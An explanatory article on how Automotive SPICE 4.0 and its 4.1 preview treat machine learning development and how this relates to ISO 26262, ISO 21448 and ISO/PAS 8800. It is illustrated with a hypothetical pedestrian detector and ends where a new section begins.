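# Machine learning in Automotive SPICE 4.0 and its relation to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

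## What Automotive SPICE measures and why machine learning was added

Automotive SPICE (Systems Process Improvement and Capability dEtermination) is a model for judging how capably a company develops electronics and software for vehicles. It does not judge the finished product. An assessor examines how a supplier writes requirements, designs, tests, plans and handles changes, and grades each of these processes from 0 to 5. Carmakers use the grades to evaluate suppliers, and suppliers use them to find weaknesses in their own work.

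Version 4.0, released on 29 November 2023, extended the model to machine learning, meaning software that gets its behaviour from training on data. For example, a supplier might build a pedestrian detector for a carmaker, using a neural network to mark the people in each image from a camera behind the windscreen so that the car can brake for them. Under the previous version, an assessor could grade the supplier's project planning and the hand-written software around the network, but had no process designed for the network itself.

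### Who writes the model and what makes it binding

The German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA) owns the Automotive SPICE trademark. Its Quality Management Center (VDA QMC) publishes the model, which the centre's Working Group 13 writes. *Automotive SPICE 4.1* (Harman, 2026), a set of slides by a group member from the supplier Valeo, lists eighteen core members: six vehicle makers (Audi, BMW, MAN, Mercedes-Benz, Porsche and VW), eleven suppliers, including Bosch, ZF, Infineon and Nvidia, and the VDA itself. Albrecht Wlokka of Bosch heads the group. Companies graded under the model therefore help write it, alongside the customers that demand the grades.

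The model predates the VDA's authorship of it. According to VDA QMC's *Automotive SPICE Process Assessment / Reference Model* (2017), which is version 3.1, carmakers first developed it by consensus in an Automotive Special Interest Group, which they ran jointly with the Procurement Forum and the SPICE User Group. A draft appeared in May 2005, and the first formal release followed in August. Working Group 13 took over with version 3.0 in 2015 and issued version 3.1 in November 2017. The version history in VDA QMC's *Automotive SPICE Process Assessment / Reference Model* (2023) calls version 4.0 a "complete revision".

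Alongside the model, the VDA sells guidelines for interpreting and rating the processes. The March draft of VDA's *Automotive SPICE Guidelines* (2026) is headed "Non-binding VDA recommendation", so any obligation has to come from the customer, who can make a target capability level a condition of the supply contract. The guidelines allow for this by listing supplier evaluation and evidence for production approval among the reasons for an assessment, and by calling for a target level for each process before the assessment begins.

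### From evidence to a capability level

Version 4.0 describes each of its 32 processes in four parts: a purpose, outcomes, base practices and information items. The outcomes are the observable results of achieving the purpose. Assessors look for signs of those outcomes in base practices, which are activities, and information items, which are pieces of content. For example, the purpose of Supplier Monitoring (ACQ.4) is to track and assess an external supplier's performance against agreed commitments, and one of its outcomes is that customer and supplier carry out the joint activities they agreed on.

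An information item is a guide to what the assessor should look for in whatever the supplier has produced, though newcomers often mistake it for a document the supplier has to produce. One test report may contain several information items, and one item may be spread across several files. VDA QMC also warns against treating practices and information items as a mandatory checklist. The assessor reads documents and tool repositories, interviews the people who did the work, and then forms a judgement.

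That judgement leads to one of six capability levels. Each level above 0 adds one or two process attributes, which are measurable properties of a process.

| Level | Name | What it means | Process attributes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | Nobody performs the process, or it fails its purpose | None |
| 1 | Performed | The process achieves its purpose | PA 1.1 process performance |
| 2 | Managed | The team plans, monitors and adjusts the work and keeps its results under control | PA 2.1 process performance management; PA 2.2 work product management |
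| 3 | Established | The team works by a defined process | PA 3.1 process definition; PA 3.2 process deployment |
| 4 | Predictable | The process runs within defined limits, and the team uses measurements to find causes of variation | PA 4.1 quantitative analysis; PA 4.2 quantitative control |
| 5 | Innovating | The organisation keeps improving the process as its own needs change | PA 5.1 process innovation; PA 5.2 process innovation implementation |

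An assessor does not choose a level directly. The assessor rates each attribute on a four-point scale that corresponds to percentages of achievement:

- N, not achieved: 0 to 15%
- P, partially achieved: above 15% and up to 50%
- L, largely achieved: above 50% and up to 85%
- F, fully achieved: above 85%

A fixed rule then turns the ratings into a level. A process reaches a level if the attributes of that level are at least largely achieved (L) and all attributes of lower levels are fully achieved (F). Level 1 requires an L or an F on PA 1.1. Level 2 requires an F on PA 1.1 and at least an L on both PA 2.1 and PA 2.2. Level 3 requires an F on all three of those attributes and at least an L on both PA 3.1 and PA 3.2.

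Suppose an assessor examines how the supplier trains its pedestrian detector and puts PA 1.1 at 90%, PA 2.1 at 70% and PA 2.2 at 55%. The ratings are F, L and L, and the process is at level 2. If the assessor had put PA 1.1 at 80%, its rating would be L and the process would fall to level 1, even with the same planning and document control. A small difference around 85% can therefore change the level, while scores of 51% and 84% get the same letter. Assessors may split P and L into halves, at 32.5% and 67.5%, which makes the ratings finer but doesn't change the rule for levels.

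The percentages are judgements, so two assessors can differ. VDA QMC's *Automotive SPICE Working Group 13* gives better comparability and reproducibility as a reason for standardising the assessment procedure. The guidelines provide rating rules only for levels 1 to 3, because most assessments in the industry go no higher and VDA found too little experience with levels 4 and 5 to write rules for them. Each process gets its own level, so an assessment gives a supplier a profile, perhaps level 2 in project management and level 1 in training. A carmaker that speaks of "a level 2 supplier" is using shorthand for that profile.

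Automotive SPICE does not prescribe a development method. VDA QMC separates three meanings of the word "process": what a team must achieve and why, how a company has decided to achieve it, and what people actually do. The model covers only the first. It does not fix an order of work or a set of documents, and it leaves templates, tools and workflows to the company. Harman infers that agile development cannot contradict Automotive SPICE, since agile practices mainly concern the how. This is true by definition but a little too optimistic in practice. A team that writes code first and never records its reasons breaks no rule about method, but it will struggle to show an assessor the required outcomes, and Harman advises against working this way in series projects in its slides.

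### Why learned behaviour needed processes of its own

In version 4.0, VDA QMC defines machine learning as the ability of software to learn from given training data and apply what it has learned to similar tasks. For the pedestrian detector, people first draw boxes around the pedestrians in many camera images. A training algorithm then feeds the images to the network and adjusts the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, until its output matches the boxes closely enough.

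Developers divide the labelled images into three sets. Of a million images, for example, 800,000 might be training data, which the algorithm uses to set the network's weights. Another 100,000 might be validation data, which the developers use to compare versions of the network as they work. The last 100,000 would be test data, which they don't use until the network is finished. Developers keep the sets separate because a network can do very well on images used to develop it and much worse on new ones. Even a careful split can make the test score too high if neighbouring frames from one drive end up in both the training and test data, because the test then contains near copies of images the network was trained on.

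Validation data also help developers choose the hyperparameters, which are the values that control training and that developers set between training runs. VDA QMC gives as examples the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the loss function (the formula for how wrong an output is) and the depth of the model. Validation data are unrelated to the Automotive SPICE process VAL.1 Validation, which provides evidence that the delivered product satisfies expectations for its intended use.

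The software engineering processes, SWE.1 to SWE.6, assume that engineers turn requirements into an architecture, the architecture into a detailed design, and the design into units. The engineers then verify the units individually and in combination. For unit verification, Automotive SPICE gives source code files and an object file as examples of a unit. If such software fails to meet a requirement, an engineer can trace the requirement to the function that should fulfil it, read the function and correct it.

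A neural network breaks this chain in several places. No engineer wrote code specifically for people at dusk, so there is no such code to review, and a human reader can learn almost nothing from the weights. If the detector misses people at dusk, the cause may well be that the training data contained too few such scenes, but SWE.1 to SWE.6 do not require anyone to decide which scenes a data set should contain. The requirement also has a different form, typically a rate such as finding 98% of pedestrians within 40 metres (again illustrative), so a single missed person does not show whether the network meets it. Repairs are also harder to confine. An engineer who corrects a function can usually say what else depends on it, whereas retraining on more dusk images may also change how the network behaves in daylight.

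Working Group 13 set up a sub-group on machine learning before the new version appeared, and its leader presented the plans in VDA QMC's *Status and Outlook to Automotive SPICE 4.0* (2022). Version 4.0 added a machine learning engineering group (MLE), with processes for requirements (MLE.1), architecture (MLE.2), training (MLE.3) and model testing (MLE.4). It also added a supporting process, SUP.11, for managing the data. The new group extends the software processes, since machine learning requirements derive from software requirements.

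### Base processes and plug-ins

Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), a consultancy's overview, reports that version 4.0 added ten processes and removed ten little-used ones. The new processes are five for machine learning, four for hardware engineering, and Validation. VDA's *Automotive SPICE Guidelines* (2023) name hardware and machine learning as the major additions. The working group also drew up a new recommended assessment scope, because the effort would have grown with each domain if every assessment had to cover them all.

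It starts from five base processes, which every assessment should include: project management (MAN.3), quality assurance (SUP.1), configuration management (SUP.8), problem resolution management (SUP.9) and change request management (SUP.10). To these the parties add at least one plug-in, a set of engineering processes for the kind of development that the project involves. There are four plug-ins:

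- system engineering, SYS.2 to SYS.5
- software engineering, SWE.1 to SWE.6
- hardware engineering, HWE.1 to HWE.4
- machine learning, MLE.1 to MLE.4 together with SUP.11

The base and the machine learning plug-in together contain ten processes to rate, and adding software engineering brings the total to sixteen. Other processes, such as risk management and validation, are optional. The scope is a recommendation, like the rest of the guidelines, but VDA expects anyone who departs from it to document the reason. A supplier's lack of evidence is not a valid reason to drop a process and usually results in a rating of N (not achieved).

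### Three safety documents, and audits

A capability level describes how a supplier works, while three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) address whether the resulting product is safe enough. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a faulty chip that stops the pedestrian detector. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the absence of unreasonable risk from a function that is insufficient even when nothing has broken, as when a detector misses a person in a dark coat. ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification from 2024, covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

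An assessment also differs from an audit, though people in the industry often use the words loosely. An audit is an independent, documented check of how far a project meets set criteria, which may be policies, procedures or requirements. If the supplier's own procedure requires a second person to check every hundredth labelled image, an auditor checks whether someone did. An Automotive SPICE assessor rates the capability of the whole process against the model, on the scale from 0 to 5. The supplier might follow its labelling procedure exactly and still get a poor rating because the procedure omits something the process has to achieve.

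### The status of version 4.1

VDA QMC's *Automotive SPICE Process Assessment / Reference Model* (2026), dated 16 April, is a preview of version 4.1, the successor to version 4.0. It accompanied the draft third edition of the guidelines, and only the guidelines were open to comment. According to Harman, some 20 sources had submitted about 300 comments by mid-May. A VDA QMC (2026) status list dated 3 June shows the third edition as approved and expected in July.

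The VDA's web shop now sells the third edition of the *Automotive SPICE Guidelines* (2026), dated July 2026. It replaces the second edition, and assessors can apply it from its publication in the shop. The listing includes no transition period.

The release date of the model itself is less clear. The shop's text refers to version 4.1 as already published, but VDA QMC's download page, *Automotive SPICE Publications*, still showed 4.0 as the newest version in late July. intacs, the association that owns the certification scheme for assessors, now offers training material comparing the two versions. It is marked "released on 24 August 2026", which could refer to the model or to the slides. Either way, version 4.1 was out by late August. No separate start date for its use has been found, and a supplier whose contract names version 4.0 will presumably be assessed against that version until the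 parties agree otherwise. The two versions differ little. Harman calls 4.1 a minor update, the process groups are the same, and only one base practice, in MLE.2, is on the list of expected removals.

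## What the machine learning processes require

The machine learning processes apply to only part of a product's software. In the software architecture process (SWE.2), engineers identify which elements to develop with machine learning. Those elements go through MLE.1 to MLE.4, and ordinary components go through detailed design (SWE.3) and unit verification (SWE.4). Engineers then combine both kinds of element in software integration (SWE.5). In the pedestrian detection software, the neural network would go through the MLE processes, and the code that reads the camera and requests braking would go through SWE.3 and SWE.4.

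Work on the network starts with requirements, but the team rarely completes the steps in a single pass. VDA QMC calls the use of these processes "highly iterative" because the team may return to the architecture or the data after poor training results. It tells assessors not to treat such changes as a sign of failure.

### MLE.1: requirements for the model and its data

MLE.1 refines the software requirements that involve machine learning into a set of machine learning (ML) requirements. Suppose the software has to find 98% of pedestrians within 40 metres, by day and by night. The team turns this into requirements for the model, such as a detection rate, a limit on false alarms and a maximum time per image. It also writes ML data requirements, which specify the images.

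ML data requirements list data characteristics and the distribution the team expects for each. A data characteristic is a property that can vary within the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system has to work. VDA QMC gives gender, weather and street conditions as examples. For the detector, the team might ask for 30% of images at night, 20% in rain and 10% in fog (illustrative figures). The team also has to decide here how many dusk scenes the data set should contain. In the March 2026 draft of its guidelines, VDA also expects requirements on labelling quality and on the integrity, format and origin of the data.

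The team then structures and prioritises the requirements and analyses whether they are correct, feasible and testable. The requirement "Detects pedestrians reliably" would not be testable. Another practice concerns the ML operating environment, the infrastructure and information that the model needs to run. For example, finding a person at 40 metres in the dark may require a sharper image than the camera interface delivers.

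As evidence, an assessor expects the ML requirements, their attributes such as priority, the analysis results, and signs that the ML requirements are consistent with the software requirements and have been communicated to the people who need them. VDA QMC uses "agreed" to mean a shared understanding of the content, and formal approval matters only from capability level 2.

### SUP.11: collecting, labelling and checking the data

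The purpose of SUP.11 is to align the data with the ML data requirements, maintain their integrity and quality, and make them available. The supplier first sets up a data management system. It has to support activities such as collection and labelling, cover the relevant sources, track the status of the data through their life cycle, and give access to the people who supply or use the data. For simple cases, VDA accepts a storage system with metadata kept in the files. A million images labelled by an outside company will need a more extensive system. The assessor judges the system against the data requirements and the amount of data.

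The supplier also develops a data quality approach, consisting of criteria and ways to check them. VDA QMC suggests criteria such as relevant sources, reliable and consistent labels, and completeness against the data requirements. The approach must include activities that help avoid bias, such as sampling bias and feedback loop bias. Sampling bias arises when the collected data misrepresents the people or conditions on the road, perhaps because most drives took place in one city in summer. Feedback loop bias arises when a system's own output shapes the data that developers later train it on. For example, if the supplier kept only images in which an earlier detector had found somebody, the people it missed would never enter the data.

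The team then collects raw images according to the data requirements, labels and structures them, and checks them against the criteria, for instance by reviewing a sample. If reviewers find wrong labels in 20 of 1,000 images, that suggests an error rate of about 2%, or roughly 2,000 mislabelled images in a test set of 100,000. Such data cannot fairly test a detector that is allowed to miss only 2% of pedestrians, because the labelling error rate is as high as the permitted miss rate. VDA QMC sets no minimum for label accuracy, so the supplier has to derive one from its own requirements.

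The evidence for SUP.11 consists of the data management system, the data quality approach, the data and records of communication. Many companies collect data centrally for several projects, but VDA limits the assessment to the data management that the assessed project needs. A supplier that meets SUP.11 under version 4.0 should not need to change anything for 4.1. In the preview of 4.1, VDA QMC keeps the six practices, eight notes and four information items, and changes little beyond grammar.

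### MLE.2: the architecture

The purpose of MLE.2 is to establish and evaluate an ML architecture that supports training and deployment. Machine learning researchers mostly use "architecture" to mean the layers of a network, but VDA QMC also includes the software around the network. Preprocessing might normalise the images or create altered copies for training, and postprocessing might turn the raw output into boxes. Engineers develop this surrounding software under SWE.3 and SWE.4. The description of the network itself may cover layers and activation functions but need not cover individual neurons.

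The team also sets a range and an initial value for each hyperparameter. As an illustration, it might start with a learning rate of 0.001 and allow values from 0.0001 to 0.01. VDA expects reasons for these choices. Other practices cover the analysis of the architecture and the interfaces between its elements. Teams typically document each interface by name, type, range, unit and direction. An assessor looks for the documented architecture, the hyperparameters, the analysis results, and evidence of consistency and communication.

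Version 4.0 has a separate practice for resource consumption objectives during training and deployment: MLE.2.BP5, the fifth base practice of MLE.2. For the detector, these objectives might be limits on memory and computing time on the vehicle's chip. In the 4.1 preview, VDA QMC removes this practice and its outcome, and resource consumption becomes one example in a note on the analysis of the architecture. The same analysis must now support project estimates, and the team must document the rationale for its design decisions.

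The removal probably matters less than it seems, because a limit such as 50 milliseconds for the detector to process an image can still be an ML requirement under MLE.1, which the team then has to test under MLE.4. However, a supplier that never wrote such a requirement no longer has a prompt to consider processing time, and may discover only at integration that the network is too slow. The two 2026 drafts also conflict, since VDA still describes the objectives as required for all resource-critical elements.

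### MLE.3: training and validation

In MLE.3 the team optimises the model to meet the ML requirements. It first specifies an approach that sets out the criteria for starting and ending the training, the methods for tuning hyperparameters, the rules for creating and changing the data set, and the training environment. It then selects training and validation data from the SUP.11 collection. Depending on the requirements, the selection may include normal cases as well as unexpected cases and corner cases, such as a person half hidden behind a parked van.

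The team trains the network until it meets the exit criteria, then summarises the results and communicates the agreed model. The assessor expects to see the written approach, the data set, the trained model, its final hyperparameter values, and evidence that the data set matches the data requirements.

Training and validation data do not always have to be separate from the start. In k-fold cross-validation, developers divide the data into k parts and train k times, each time holding back a different part for validation. With five parts, each image is used four times for training and once for validation. VDA QMC accepts this, and under the guidelines assessors may not lower a supplier's rating for using such a method.

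Version 4.0 equates ML validation with optimising hyperparameters. In the preview of 4.1, VDA QMC calls it one step in optimising the model, after which developers may change the hyperparameters or the data if performance falls short. The new wording is closer to practice, because a team that finds poor results at dusk is at least as likely to add dusk images as to adjust the learning rate. The preview also drops a note that the training environment should reflect the environment of the deployed model.

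### MLE.4: testing the trained and the deployed model

The purpose of MLE.4 is to ensure that the trained model and the deployed model both comply with the ML requirements. The team begins with a test approach. In version 4.0 this includes:

- test scenarios, and how often each occurs in the test data set
- the expected result for each test datum, which for the detector is one image
- entry and exit criteria
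- the way of creating and changing the data set
- the test infrastructure

VDA QMC defines a test scenario as one combination of values for all the data characteristics. For example, three types of weather (sun, rain and fog), two road surfaces (asphalt and gravel) and two light levels (day and night) make 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 scenarios. Suppose the supplier tests 1,000 images in each scenario, with one pedestrian per image, and the detector finds 99% of the pedestrians in eleven scenarios and 91% in the twelfth, fog on gravel at night.

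| | Images | Found | Missed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven scenarios together | 11,000 | 10,890 | 110 | 99% |
| Fog, gravel, night | 1,000 | 910 | 90 | 91% |
| All twelve | 12,000 | 11,800 | 200 | 98.3% |

The detector passes if the 98% threshold applies to the whole test set, but fails if it applies to each scenario. Chance does not explain the weak result, because a detector with a true rate of 98% would miss about 20 people in 1,000, give or take four or five. The average also depends on the mix of images. If the test set followed the frequency of conditions on the road and foggy nights on gravel made up only 1% of it, the same detector's average would rise to 98.9%. In the May 2023 draft of its guidelines, VDA allowed suppliers to set the number of images by how often a scenario occurs or by how critical it is. Critical but rare scenarios need the number of images to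 be set by criticality, or a threshold of their own.

Version 4.0 lists pass/fail criteria for ordinary software verification (SWE.6) but not in the machine learning test approach. VDA QMC adds them in the 4.1 preview. Without them, a team could choose its threshold after seeing the 98.3%. But the preview does not require a criterion for each scenario, so a single overall threshold of 98% would still count as a pass/fail criterion. The carmaker has to specify in its requirements whether each scenario needs its own.

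Testing every combination also requires many more images as characteristics are added. Three more characteristics with three values each would increase the number of scenarios from 12 to 324, which would require 324,000 images at 1,000 per scenario.

The team takes the test images from the SUP.11 collection and must not train on them. VDA also bans major changes based on the test results, because each round of optimisation leaks some information about the test set into the model. If the supplier saw the 91%, studied the 90 missed pedestrians and retrained until the detector found them, a second test on the same images would be a poor measure of its performance on other foggy nights. After a failed test, VDA expects the supplier to check whether the data set is still reliable and to replace it if necessary.

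The trained model often needs powerful hardware, so after it passes testing, the team derives a deployed model that can run in the vehicle. Developers commonly store the weights with less precision to save memory, which can change some detections. A model that scored 98.3% might drop to 97.8% after conversion (illustrative figures), so the team tests again before handing the deployed model to software integration. VDA QMC allows different test sets for the two models, but a supplier that wants to measure the effect of the conversion should run both on the same images.

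The evidence for MLE.4 is the test approach, the test data set, the test results for the trained and deployed models, the deployed model itself, and evidence of consistency and communication.

### How the links run

Bidirectional traceability means that a reader can follow a link in either direction, from a requirement to its test and back. VDA QMC asks for these links in version 4.0:

| Item | Linked to | Practice |
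|---|---|---|
| ML requirements | Software requirements or software architecture | MLE.1.BP5 |
| ML architecture | ML requirements | MLE.2.BP6 |
| Training and validation data set | ML data requirements | MLE.3.BP4 |
| Test approach | ML requirements | MLE.4.BP6 |
| Test data set | ML data requirements | MLE.4.BP6 |
| Test results | Test approach | MLE.4.BP6 |

With these links, the supplier can investigate the 91% result. An engineer can trace it to the test approach and the ML requirement, then to the data requirement for fog, and finally to the training data. If the data requirement specifies 10% fog and the training set contains 2%, the shortage of fog data is the likely cause. This case also shows why VDA QMC warns that a link between two items does not make them consistent, since the training data were linked to the requirement but did not meet it.

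None of the links includes the trained model, so the team has to rely on configuration management (SUP.8) to determine which data and hyperparameter values produced a particular version.

### The rating rules

The guidelines contain one rating rule for the first base practice (BP1) of each of the five processes. The assessor still has to rate each process as a whole. The table compares the March 2026 draft with the May 2023 draft of the previous edition.

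| Process | Rule in VDA's 2026 draft | Change from VDA's 2023 draft |
|---|---|---|
| MLE.1 | At most P if the data requirements omit data characteristics or non-functional requirements | "And" became "or", so one omission is now enough |
| MLE.2 | At most P if the architecture omits elements needed to train, deploy and test the model | None |
| MLE.3 | No lower rating for using a validation method that needs no separate data sets at the start | VDA dropped a limit of P for approaches without hyperparameter tuning, data set creation or a training environment |
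| MLE.4 | At most P if the team uses the test set for major changes or optimisation | VDA dropped a limit of P for approaches without scenarios, quantities per scenario, expected results or infrastructure |
| SUP.11 | Lower rating if the data management system does not support the required activities | None |

Dropping the two limits leaves more to the assessor's judgement. The practices still list the elements the limits covered, so an assessor can lower a supplier's rating for leaving out test scenarios, but no rule now sets by how much. This fits poorly with VDA's aim of comparable results. The 2023 draft already included pass/fail criteria in the test approach, but its limit of P did not apply to them.

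Another rule connects MLE.1 with project management. Under the 2026 draft, if the analysis of ML requirements is weak on technical feasibility, the assessor must also lower the rating of the feasibility practice in MAN.3. Under the 2023 draft, the two ratings only had to be consistent. The final rules in the third edition may differ from the March draft in places.

### Outside criticism

*Critical Analysis of ASPICE® 4.0 Machine Learning Engineering Process Requirements* (Lami and Falcini, 2026) compares the new processes with the state of the art in machine learning development. Lami and Falcini regard version 4.0 as a "first baseline" and offer their analysis as input for the working groups' next improvements. It is unclear whether the analysis influenced version 4.1, because VDA QMC describes the changes only as "t.b.c." in the preview's version history. The preview contains no numerical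 minimums for data quality or test coverage.

### Behaviour after release

MLE.4 covers deriving the deployed model, testing it and passing it on for integration. It does not cover the model's use on the road, although the term "deployed model" can give that impression. No practice in MLE.1 to MLE.4 requires the supplier to monitor the detector in customers' cars, in version 4.0 or in the preview of 4.1.

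SUP.11 comes closest to requiring suppliers to monitor how a model performs after release. Its third practice requires the supplier to monitor its data sources continuously for changes, and VDA QMC adds in a note that this monitoring should include the ODD and may lead to new ML requirements. If electric scooters become common in a city, for example, the supplier should notice that its images contain few people riding them and revise its data requirements. The practice concerns changes in the world that the data represent, so a supplier could do it well and still not know how often its detector misses people in the vehicles already sold.

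## What the three ISO documents require of a learned component

If a car with the supplier's pedestrian detector fails to brake for someone crossing the road, the cause of the failure determines which ISO document applies.

| Why the car did not brake | Document that addresses the cause |
|---|---|
| The chip failed and the detector stopped | ISO 26262 |
| A programming error shifted every box to the left | ISO 26262 |
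| Fog blurred the person's outline, and nothing was broken | ISO 21448 |
| The network had learned from too few foggy images | ISO 21448 in general terms, ISO/PAS 8800 in detail |

The last two rows may describe the same accident, since a shortage of foggy images is one reason a network fails in fog.

### ISO 26262: faults and the ASIL

Work under ISO 26262 starts with the vehicle. In a hazard analysis and risk assessment, engineers (usually the carmaker's) consider how a malfunction could make the vehicle behave dangerously, and in which driving situations. They rate each combination on three scales:

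- severity: how badly people could be hurt, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries)
- exposure: how likely the vehicle is to be in that situation, from E0 (practically never) to E4 (high probability)
- controllability: whether the driver or others could still avoid the harm, from C0 (generally yes) to C3 (fewer than 90% of them could)

The standard combines the ratings with a lookup table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower total, or a zero on any scale, requires only ordinary quality management.

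For example, the chip that runs the detector might fail while a person is crossing. The collision could be fatal (S3), and the engineers estimate that the car spends a few percent of its operating time where people cross in front of it (E3). If they expect at least nine in ten drivers to brake in time, controllability is C2, the total is 8 and the hazard gets ASIL B. In a car that drives itself while its occupant reads, the same failure would get C3, and so ASIL C. The ASIL therefore depends on the car as well as the detector, though these ratings are only illustrative.

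The engineers then write a safety goal for the hazard, such as "a fault shall not disable pedestrian braking without a warning". The goal inherits the hazard's ASIL. The requirements they derive from it for the detector's hardware and software inherit the same ASIL, unless they split a requirement between sufficiently independent elements. A false detection needs a separate analysis, because a car that brakes hard when no pedestrian is there may be hit from behind.

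An ASIL does not specify how many pedestrians the detector must find. ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, and at ASIL C the target is fewer than one violation of the safety goal in ten million hours. If the detector missed 2% of pedestrians and the car met ten an hour, it would miss one every five hours, which is two million times the ASIL C limit. Most misses would harm nobody, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but the gap is still too large to treat misses as another kind of hardware failure.

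ISO 26262 does not cover such misses. The introduction to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) explains that ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe and deals with faults that make the system deviate from that function.

### Where the software measures fit poorly

Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers software, in steps similar to SWE.1 to SWE.6. For many of these steps, it lists methods, with recommendations that vary by ASIL. This approach works well for the code that scales the images, the code that requests braking and the program that does the network's arithmetic. Engineers can also protect the stored weights against memory faults, for instance with a checksum.

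Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. It measures how much of a program the tests have run, and low coverage is a sign that some behaviour is untested. Part 6 of ISO 26262 highly recommends branch coverage, which checks that tests have taken each path at every decision, for ASIL B to D. At ASIL D it also highly recommends a stricter measure, which checks that tests have shown each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. But a neural network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions with different weights, so a single daytime photograph may run almost every line. The supplier could therefore report nearly full coverage without having tested one image taken at dusk.

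Unit-level specification has a similar problem. An engineer can specify that a layer multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds the results, and a tester can check the sums. But the engineer can't specify what each filter in that layer should respond to, because training determines that. The layer can therefore meet its specification even when the network fails to detect people.

Part 6's methods for deriving test cases apply better to a neural network. Testers divide the inputs into classes that the software should treat alike, test values at the boundaries and use experience to guess where errors lie. The classes are less reliable for a network, since it may detect a person in one image and miss the same person in a nearly identical one. A tester therefore needs many images per class, while one test per class might be enough for ordinary software.

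### ISO 21448: the pedestrian in fog

A detector can miss a person in a pale coat in fog even when every chip and every line of code works as designed. Engineers using ISO 21448 analyse this as a chain of events. The fog and the pale coat form a triggering condition, which activates a functional insufficiency, a weakness the detector already had. The detector draws no box around the person, the car drives on, and harm follows if the person is in its path and the driver does not react in time.

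ISO distinguishes two types of functional insufficiency. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, for example when the network cannot separate a faint outline from a grey background. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the requirements, for example when none of them mentions fog. The two need different remedies, because more training may not close a gap that nobody has noticed. ISO concedes that one could call both systematic faults, which would bring them under ISO 26262, but considers the measures against them specific to ISO 21448. It also lists functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms within the scope of ISO 21448.

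The standard divides scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a person in daylight, whom the detector finds | Area 2: a person in fog, whom tests show it often misses |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: an untested situation that it would handle | Area 3: an untested situation in which it would miss someone |

Engineers try to make areas 2 and 3 small enough for the remaining risk to be acceptable. For the known fog problem, they could add radar, limit the car's speed in fog or hand control back to the driver. Area 3 is harder because nobody can write a test for a situation they have not thought of. Long drives, simulation and searches for unusual combinations can uncover such situations, but they cannot show that none remain.

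The engineers therefore need an acceptance criterion, which defines when the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable. ISO's example is one accident per X kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. A validation target is the result that would support the claim that the system meets this criterion, such as a test drive of a given length without hazardous behaviour.

Suppose the limit is one hazardous miss per million kilometres. If the true rate were exactly that, a drive of three million kilometres would pass without a miss about 5% of the time, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. Driving three million kilometres without a miss therefore supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that the rate is within the limit. If only 1% of the drive took place in fog, however, those 30,000 kilometres support a limit of only one miss per 10,000 kilometres in fog. As with the 98.3% test result under MLE.4, a good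 overall result can hide a weak condition.

The evidence includes the identified hazards and triggering conditions, the test strategy, the results for known and unknown scenarios, and a recommendation on release. ISO added a clause on the operation phase in the 2022 edition, so the work continues after customers receive the car.

The standard also has an annex section, D.2, listed as "Implications for Machine Learning" in *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023). The annex is informative, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on it.

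### ISO/PAS 8800: what it adds

ISO issues a publicly available specification (PAS) when an industry needs a document sooner than a full International Standard could be ready. A PAS requires less formal agreement than a standard and can last at most six years, after which ISO converts it into a standard or withdraws it. ISO 21448 began as a PAS in 2019. ISO/PAS 8800, titled *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), costs 227 Swiss francs, so "publicly available" does not mean free.

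ISO/PAS 8800 covers output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements in the vehicle. It can therefore apply to all the causes in the table at the start of this section when they affect the network. ISO says the document tailors or extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for insufficiencies. It does not replace either standard, and the hazard analysis is still done under them. It also applies to some systems outside ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance.

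ISO does not set a minimum detection rate because it considers detailed requirements impossible when applications vary so widely and the technology changes so quickly. Instead, the supplier has to build an assurance argument for its own project, which is a reasoned case, backed by evidence, that the AI system is safe enough for its use. This approach is sensible, but it relies heavily on the judgment of the people who write and review the argument.

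The most useful public illustration comes from Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, which follows a camera-based traffic sign detector through the AI safety lifecycle. Its main development phases are as follows:

| Phase | Main work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Refine the requirements that come from the vehicle level and define the inputs the AI system must handle | Input space definition, AI safety requirements, known insufficiencies |
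| Design | Choose and justify the AI technology, architecture and development measures | Architecture, development process, implemented component |
| Data | Analyse how flaws in the data could violate the safety requirements, and prevent or reduce them | Dataset lifecycle, dataset requirements, safety analyses, outputs of each phase |
| Verification and validation | Test the component, the integrated AI system and its safety within the larger system | Verification report, integrated system, validation report |

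### From an accident rate to a requirement on the network

Hawkins starts from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. The camera records each sign in many frames, so the system architect works out in how many of those frames the component must detect the sign for the car to stop safely. This gives a requirement to detect stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres. Two further requirements limit false detections and position errors.

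The chance that a detector misses a sign or pedestrian in several consecutive frames depends on whether the misses are independent. If they were, a detector with a 5% miss rate per frame would miss a person in five consecutive frames about once in three million times. But fog that hides someone in one frame will probably hide them in the next. In the worst case, all the misses fall on the same 5% of people, and the chance is one in twenty. A supplier that relies on repeated frames therefore has to measure how often misses occur together.

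Developers also need a score to train and test against. Hawkins requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. This score combines missed objects, false alarms and the position of the boxes. Combining them is convenient but risky, because good box positions can make up for extra misses, so the developers have to justify that 0.90 satisfies all three original requirements.

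Under ISO/PAS 8800 the supplier must also report where the AI system falls short of its requirements, or meets them for only part of its inputs. The detector that found 91% of pedestrians in fog on gravel at night is an example. The carmaker needs that result regardless of the detector's average, because the carmaker may be the only one able to restrict the function or add another sensor.

### Architecture and data

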